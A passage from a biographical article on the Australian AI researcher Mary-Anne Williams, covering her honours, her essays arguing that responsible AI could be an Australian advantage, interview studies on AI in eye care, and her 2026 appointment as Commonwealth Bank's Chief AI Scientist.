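That second need is closer to explainable AI, which covers methods that let people see why an AI system gave a particular output. Williams wrote the chapter on it for the *Research Handbook on Big Data Law* (2021), which Vogl edited. In her UNSW profile she gives two reasons why explanations matter. People need them before they will trust a system and act on its recommendations, and regulators expect organisations to show that their algorithms obey the law, including anti-discrimination law. Users and regulators may want different things, because an explanation can be simple and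 reassuring enough to win a user's trust without being accurate enough to show a regulator whether the system discriminates.

### Honours and national service

Williams's honours come from companies, professional societies and an academy, and they recognise quite different things. After the 1995 prize for her thesis, she received two fellowships in 1996, one from the British Council and a Commonwealth Fellowship through the Australian Academy of Science. The main later ones are these:

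| Year | Honour | Awarding body |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | IBM Faculty Award | IBM |
| 2008 | Pauli Fellowship | Austrian Ministry of Science and Research |
| 2014 | Fellow | Australian Computer Society |
| 2015 | Fellow | Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) |
| 2019, 2021 and 2026 | International Faculty Award, machine learning | Google |
| 2019 or 2022 | Australasian Artificial Intelligence Distinguished Research Contribution Award | Not named by UNSW |
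| 2022 | Fellow | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) |

IBM gives competitive faculty awards to encourage university researchers to work with its staff. Williams's collaboration with the company lasted. IBM Australia was her partner on a $335,000 research council grant for 2012 to 2014, on systems that can collaborate physically and socially, and four of her doctoral students held IBM fellowships. Google also partnered with her. The company awards are therefore good evidence that industry found her work useful, but they are less independent than a vote by other researchers. UNSW does not give a subject for the Pauli Fellowship.

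In 2012 she chaired the committee covering mathematics, information and computing sciences for Excellence in Research for Australia, the Australian Research Council's national evaluation of university research. The evaluation rated each university's work in a discipline against a world standard on a five-point scale, so she oversaw judgements on most of the country's computer science departments. The role is probably the clearest sign of her standing in Australian computing at the time, though short biographies often leave it out.

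Williams also held international roles. Stanford Law School's profile of her, written during her UTS years, lists her as an editorial board member of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and a director of KR Inc., a scientific foundation for research on knowledge representation. She sat on the committee for the Eugene L. Lawler Award, which the Association for Computing Machinery gives for humanitarian work in computing.

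The Australian Computer Society, the professional association for information technology, made her a fellow in 2014. It reserves that grade for members who have made a distinguished contribution to the field in Australia.

ATSE elected her the following year. It describes her as an international authority in AI and human-robot interaction whose research has "changed design paradigms in intelligent systems" and advanced decision-making under risk and uncertainty. It says IBM, Infosys, Boeing and Visual Risk have adopted results of her work, as have research groups at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and France's national research centre, CNRS.

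The claim about adoption would be more persuasive if ATSE had said which results each company adopted and how it used them. In 2024, Williams and her co-authors conceded that belief revision had had limited success in working systems. Both statements can be true, since her work on robots and risk went well beyond belief revision, but ATSE's list doesn't prove that Boeing uses maxi-adjustment.

Since 2021 Williams has chaired ATSE's Digital Futures forum, whose members include the business leader David Thodey and the computer scientist Shazia Sadiq. The academy also published her 2023 essay on responsible AI.

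UNSW's pages give different dates for the Australasian award. The research profile has 2019, in both the list of awards and the biography, while the staff page has 2022. I think 2019 is more likely. The research profile is more recent, since it includes the Google award from 2026, and 2022 was also the year of her AAAI election, so the two dates could easily have been confused. Only a record from the awarding body could confirm the date.

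The profile also mentions awards for human-AI interaction in 2017 and 2018. At least one may belong to the lab as much as to Williams, because the same page credits a 2018 Social Robot Design Award to Meg Tonkin, one of her doctoral students.

Her election as a fellow of AAAI in 2022 is the honour that matters most for her standing among AI researchers abroad. AAAI elects fellows for significant and sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. UNSW does not quote the citation for Williams, so its account doesn't show whether AAAI was honouring her work in logic, robotics or both. UNSW counts only six Australian fellows. AAAI is a large and respected scientific society, but it has no authority over the others, so UNSW overstates its position by calling it "the international peak body for AI".

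## From the UNSW innovation chair to Commonwealth Bank

In October 2020 UNSW appointed Williams to the Michael J Crouch Chair in Innovation in its business school. The chair had been vacant since 2016. Crouch, an Australian businessman and philanthropist who died in 2018, advised the school from 2001 to 2012 and, according to UNSW, gave $2 million to establish the chair. He and his family also helped set up an innovation centre on campus, where students from any faculty can design and build things.

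Williams said her main focus would be to "engage and help energise the UNSW community in innovation and entrepreneurship". She also wanted stronger links with start-ups, companies and government. She said COVID-19 had been "a kind of wild experiment" that exposed weaknesses in everything from labour markets to care for the elderly. It is hard to tell whether she succeeded in energising the university, but her teaching is better documented.

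She launched an undergraduate major in innovation, strategy and entrepreneurship in 2021 and a master's major in strategy and innovation in 2022. In 2023 she added a course on business innovation and an online module on leading it. She designed a course on innovation inside large companies for UNSW's Australian Graduate School of Management. The course combines ten "Innovation Mindset Missions" with methods such as design thinking and the lean start-up, in which a company tests a cheap early version of a product before investing heavily. She also experimented with AI in the classroom. An older UNSW profile lists a 2025 conference paper on ClassChat, an AI agent that a whole class shares. She and three colleagues intended it to get students talking and learning from one another.

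In 2022 Williams founded the UNSW Business AI Lab and became deputy director of the UNSW AI Institute. The lab studies how companies can use AI to set strategy and to start and speed up innovation. She and colleagues also wrote for managers about predicting which employees will leave and whether AI should write hospital discharge papers.

### The argument for an Australian advantage

Williams set out her public argument about AI in two essays, the first of which came from a talk to four national academies in 2018, while she was still at UTS. Williams (2019), in *The Artificial Intelligence race*, argued that Australia could not afford to go on adopting AI that other countries had developed. It had fewer than 30 AI start-ups, against 1,394 in the United States and 283 in China. The federal budget had set aside $29.9 million for AI over four years, which she worked out at 30 cents per Australian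 per year. On her figures, Canada's national strategy came to about 68 Canadian cents per person per year. (Some of the numbers need care. One chart gives DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, US$200 billion over five years, far more than its entire budget.)

She accepted that Australia could never train as many engineers as the United States or China. It could lead instead by managing AI's risks well, with the help of its legal system, its schools and universities, and a relatively inclusive society. She sorted the risks into five kinds:

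- **Economic:** automation may cost jobs or hold down wages. Her comparison is the British industrial revolution, when she says wages stagnated for 80 years.
- **Privacy:** companies and governments collect, sell and leak personal data without meaningful consent.
- **Safety:** a badly designed system fails without anyone attacking it, like an image program that confuses a dog with a muffin.
- **Security:** somebody misuses or interferes with AI on purpose, through automated hacking, for example, or fake video.
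- **Social:** biased data leads to discrimination, and manipulation and disinformation threaten democracy.

Williams called for government-enforced rules, fair access to AI with limits on the power of AI companies, responsible design, and much more education and training. She wanted all four at once because they depend on one another. She thought companies would build responsible AI only if government supplied the incentives and legal limits. She objected to leaving the rules to the companies, which were already deciding what counted as hate speech and had a conflict of interest over customers' data.

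Her second essay, *Australia's unfair advantage in the new global wave of AI innovation*, appeared in a collection on responsible AI that ATSE published in 2023 with the Australian Institute for Machine Learning. Williams defines responsible AI as a commitment to design, deploy and oversee AI systems by ethical principles, so that the safety, rights and interests of everyone affected come first. Her definition also includes obeying the law, considering long-term effects and monitoring systems after release. "Unfair advantage" is start-up slang for a strength that competitors can't easily copy.

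She argues that Australia already has institutions that make responsible AI easier to achieve, and that this should pay off commercially. She thinks organisations are slow to adopt AI largely because of its risks. Stable politics and enforceable rules can reduce those risks, keep the public's trust, and let investors and developers know what to expect. A population that likes new technology then takes up the products quickly. She adds that a multicultural society can train AI on more varied data, which should make it fairer. To be competitive, she says, Australia also needs homegrown expertise and technology.

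Like Williams, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes responsible AI as a competitive advantage for Australian industry in its page *Responsible AI*.

The argument is more convincing about what Australia should do than about why it would win. Canada and the Netherlands also have independent courts, good universities and people who like smartphones, so these strengths don't set Australia apart from them. A multicultural population provides varied training data only if somebody collects it. The 2023 essay is also inconsistent about universities, listing "existing strong ties between academia and industry" among the advantages after attributing Australia's lag partly to a lack of collaboration between the two. Williams admits in both essays that enthusiasm for technology has a drawback, because it also makes a country a ready market for foreign companies.

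Neither essay discusses people losing control of advanced AI or a catastrophe that threatens all of humanity. The closest passage is a 2019 warning about hacked or malfunctioning AI in nuclear power plants and energy grids. The subject was in the news by the second essay, as ATSE (2023) mentioned at the launch that Australia had recently signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. But an essay about national competitiveness may leave the subject out for many reasons, so the omission isn't evidence of her view.

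Williamson (2019), in *Summing up the Forum*, credited Williams with a comprehensive description of the risks she named in her 2018 talk at the forum, but complained that the speakers then moved on.

### What has happened since

Australia was slow to use the advantage Williams described. Murdoch and Thomas (2026) report in *CBA chief Matt Comyn says Australia must retain economic value of AI* that the federal government at first welcomed AI companies unconditionally and only later began to toughen its approach. In October 2026 it was preparing laws to take effect from early 2027. These would limit data centres' water and energy use, protect copyright and strengthen cybersecurity.

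The government made the change in response to public opposition to AI and data centres. This is also awkward for her argument, because she had counted Australians' openness to technology as a strength. Williams could reply that the government never carried out her plan, and that she would expect distrust where the rules lag behind. That defence is fair, but it means nobody can test her full claim until strong rules have been in force for a few years.

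The same month, Commonwealth Bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, told investors that regulation should build trust in AI and keep more of its economic value in Australia. Williams had asked for something similar in 2019, which suggests that the problem she described remained.

Banking supports her argument better, since she had named financial services as an industry in which Australia leads. Martin (2026) reports in *CommBank tops Asia-Pacific AI ranking, fast-tracks engineer training* that Commonwealth Bank came fourth in that year's Evident AI Index and was the only Asia-Pacific bank in the top ten. The index scores 50 of the world's largest banks on measures that include talent and transparency. The bank had also come fourth in 2025, before Williams joined, so she can't take credit for the position. Evident's co-founder pointed to the bank's high density of AI specialists and its fraud-detection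 tools. So an Australian company can compete by hiring skilled people, but the ranking doesn't show how much responsible AI contributed.

Days earlier, the bank had confirmed it would send engineers, starting with 20, to train with Anthropic, an American AI company. This is sensible for the bank, but it is also the kind of reliance on foreign expertise that Williams wanted Australia to outgrow. Martin also cites a survey by the data company Experian in which 72% of Australian financial institutions used AI agents to support lending decisions, but only 3% thought their data was fully ready for it.

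### Explanation and trust

Williams's national argument depends heavily on trust, which she thinks requires explanations. On her UNSW page she writes that generative AI agents use unknown data and complex models, and that even their creators can't fully explain what the agents do. Without that understanding, she argues, nobody can demonstrate how safe, fair or responsible a system is, and much of its potential benefit will be wasted.

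One step in this argument is too quick. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, although nobody fully understands how, and a hospital could test a diagnostic program in much the same way. Explanations matter more in individual cases. If a bank's program rejects your loan application, you can't tell from its good average record whether it was right about you.

Williams's work on eye care gives some evidence of what people worry about in practice. Age-related macular degeneration is a leading cause of vision loss. Clinicians often miss or misdiagnose it, and AI could help them detect it earlier and decide who needs treatment. In 2025 Angelica Ly, Sarita Herse, Williams and Fiona Stapleton published an interview study on using AI to diagnose the disease in Australia. The study was a joint project of UNSW's optometry and business schools. Macular Disease Foundation Australia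 invited people to give their views for it in *Digital Diagnosis and Artificial Intelligence*.

A follow-up paper by Nam, Ly and colleagues (2026), *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*, appears to be based on the same interviews. It reports that the team emailed 147 people between September 2022 and March 2023 and interviewed 37 of them. Ly and Herse held the interviews over Zoom, asking about people's experiences and attitudes, what would help or hinder the technology, and how they expected to use it. Nam and colleagues cite one finding from the 2025 study, that a rollout led by large companies could speed up adoption considerably, because even a few providers can change what the whole profession does.

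The follow-up focuses on one question, which asked people to name the biggest barrier in Australia to using AI or digital tools to diagnose macular disease. The four groups gave different answers, and some people named more than one barrier.

| Group | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | The cost of buying and running the system | 5 of 12 |
| Developers | Too little evidence that it is useful in practice; uncertain funding; optometrists' lack of training | 2 of 7 for each |
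| Healthcare leaders | Over-reliance on AI; unequal care | 3 of 10 for each |
| Patients | The need for human empathy and oversight | 4 of 8 |

These numbers are so small that one more interview could have changed the top answer for the developers or the leaders. The researchers also chose people from their own professional contacts, who probably knew more about AI than most. The study is useful as a list of concerns but not as a measure of how common they are.

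Only three of the 37 named a lack of trust in the technology itself, and the list of barriers has no separate entry for a lack of explanation. This doesn't refute Williams, since the question was about the biggest barrier, and people who want more evidence are partly asking for a reason to trust the system. One developer asked how a clinician could know that the system reached its answer the way the clinician would have. But cost and the need for human contact came up seven times each, and a better explanation wouldn't address either.

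Over-reliance, or trusting the program too much, is a separate problem. One leader described clinicians who stop re-checking because the program has been right for a while, and then miss a case when it is wrong. A persuasive explanation could make that worse. Nam and colleagues' recommendations include having clinicians assess each case themselves before they see the AI's answer.

### The grant with David Teece

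Williams's latest Australian Research Council grant is about managing AI agents. UNSW lists it as $540,000 for 2026 to 2029, shared with David Teece of the University of California, Berkeley. Teece is an economist best known for the idea of dynamic capabilities, a company's ability to rearrange its skills and resources as conditions change. The project is meant to produce a theory, practical methods and ways of measuring success for organisations that use generative AI agents to innovate.

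UNSW lists the grant as "Robust Intelligence: Rational Decision-Making under Risk and Uncertainty", the same title it gives the $380,000 grant that Williams held from 2016 to 2018 with Gärdenfors and the French researcher Henri Prade. The earlier project was about how software agents can make rational decisions. The new grant's summary is about how managers should use such agents, so UNSW probably copied the old title by mistake. The research council's record would show the correct title.

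### Chief AI Scientist

Commonwealth Bank announced Williams's appointment on 18 May 2026. The bank said in its release that it chose her after "an extensive global search". She had worked with the bank on the robot Chip and, since 2022, had advised Kit, a company the bank owns.

Her main duty is to lead the bank's Distinguished AI Scientists, a group of researchers in machine learning, responsible AI, AI security and generative AI. She also helps set the research agenda, recruits and develops researchers, and supports the responsible use of AI across the bank. According to her UNSW page, she is also in charge of the bank's AI Labs, AI Practice and AI Capability.

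The bank didn't announce a start date, but she was speaking as Chief AI Scientist by late July. It also didn't say whom she reports to. The most likely person is Ranil Boteju, the Chief AI Officer, who had recently joined the bank and welcomed her in the release. UNSW says she works closely with him, though that doesn't necessarily mean she reports to him.

She joined the bank as it was adding AI to more of its products. By October 2026 its systems were sending customers more than 40,000 alerts a day about unusual transactions. The bank had also given selected customers an in-app AI chat service with access to their personal and business banking details. Both are good test cases for a researcher who has spent years on privacy and trust.

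In the release, Williams said she would focus on understanding AI's effects on society and on supporting responsible innovation. Her next reported remarks came in July, in *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI* (Martin, 2026). The article describes a session at which Renée Richardson Gosline of MIT told more than 1,200 bank employees about the value of deliberate friction, meaning pauses that make people question an AI's answer before accepting it. Williams said in the article that the most valuable uses of AI free staff for higher-value work and don't replace human judgement. She thought AI suited fast data processing but not tasks that need empathy or a deeper understanding of context.

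That distinction is hard to maintain in a bank. Deciding whether to give a struggling customer more time to repay a loan takes context and empathy, but it also involves a lot of data, and lenders already use AI agents to support such decisions. An employee who approves whatever the agent recommends isn't really exercising judgement, so human judgement depends heavily on whether staff have the time and authority to disagree.

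### Continuing roles

Williams has probably given up the Crouch chair. The bank described it as her current position in May 2026, but UNSW's profile, updated since then, leaves it out. The profile isn't entirely reliable, though, because it says in one place that she was "previously" deputy director of the AI Institute and in another lists the role as current. She led the Business AI Lab until 2026 and still supervises a doctoral student in the business school, who is studying how risk-averse managers affect innovation.

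UNSW lists several other roles as current. Williams is on the board of the Australian SKA Regional Centre, which supports research with the Square Kilometre Array radio telescopes, and on the advisory board of Defence Trailblazer, which links universities with the defence industry. She advises a Sydney health district on innovation, chairs ATSE's Digital Futures forum and is an expert in residence at UNSW Founders, the university's start-up programme. She also advises Kit and CipherStash, a start-up that keeps data encrypted while people use it. UNSW's sentence about those two companies is nearly identical to one in the older profile, so it may be out of date.
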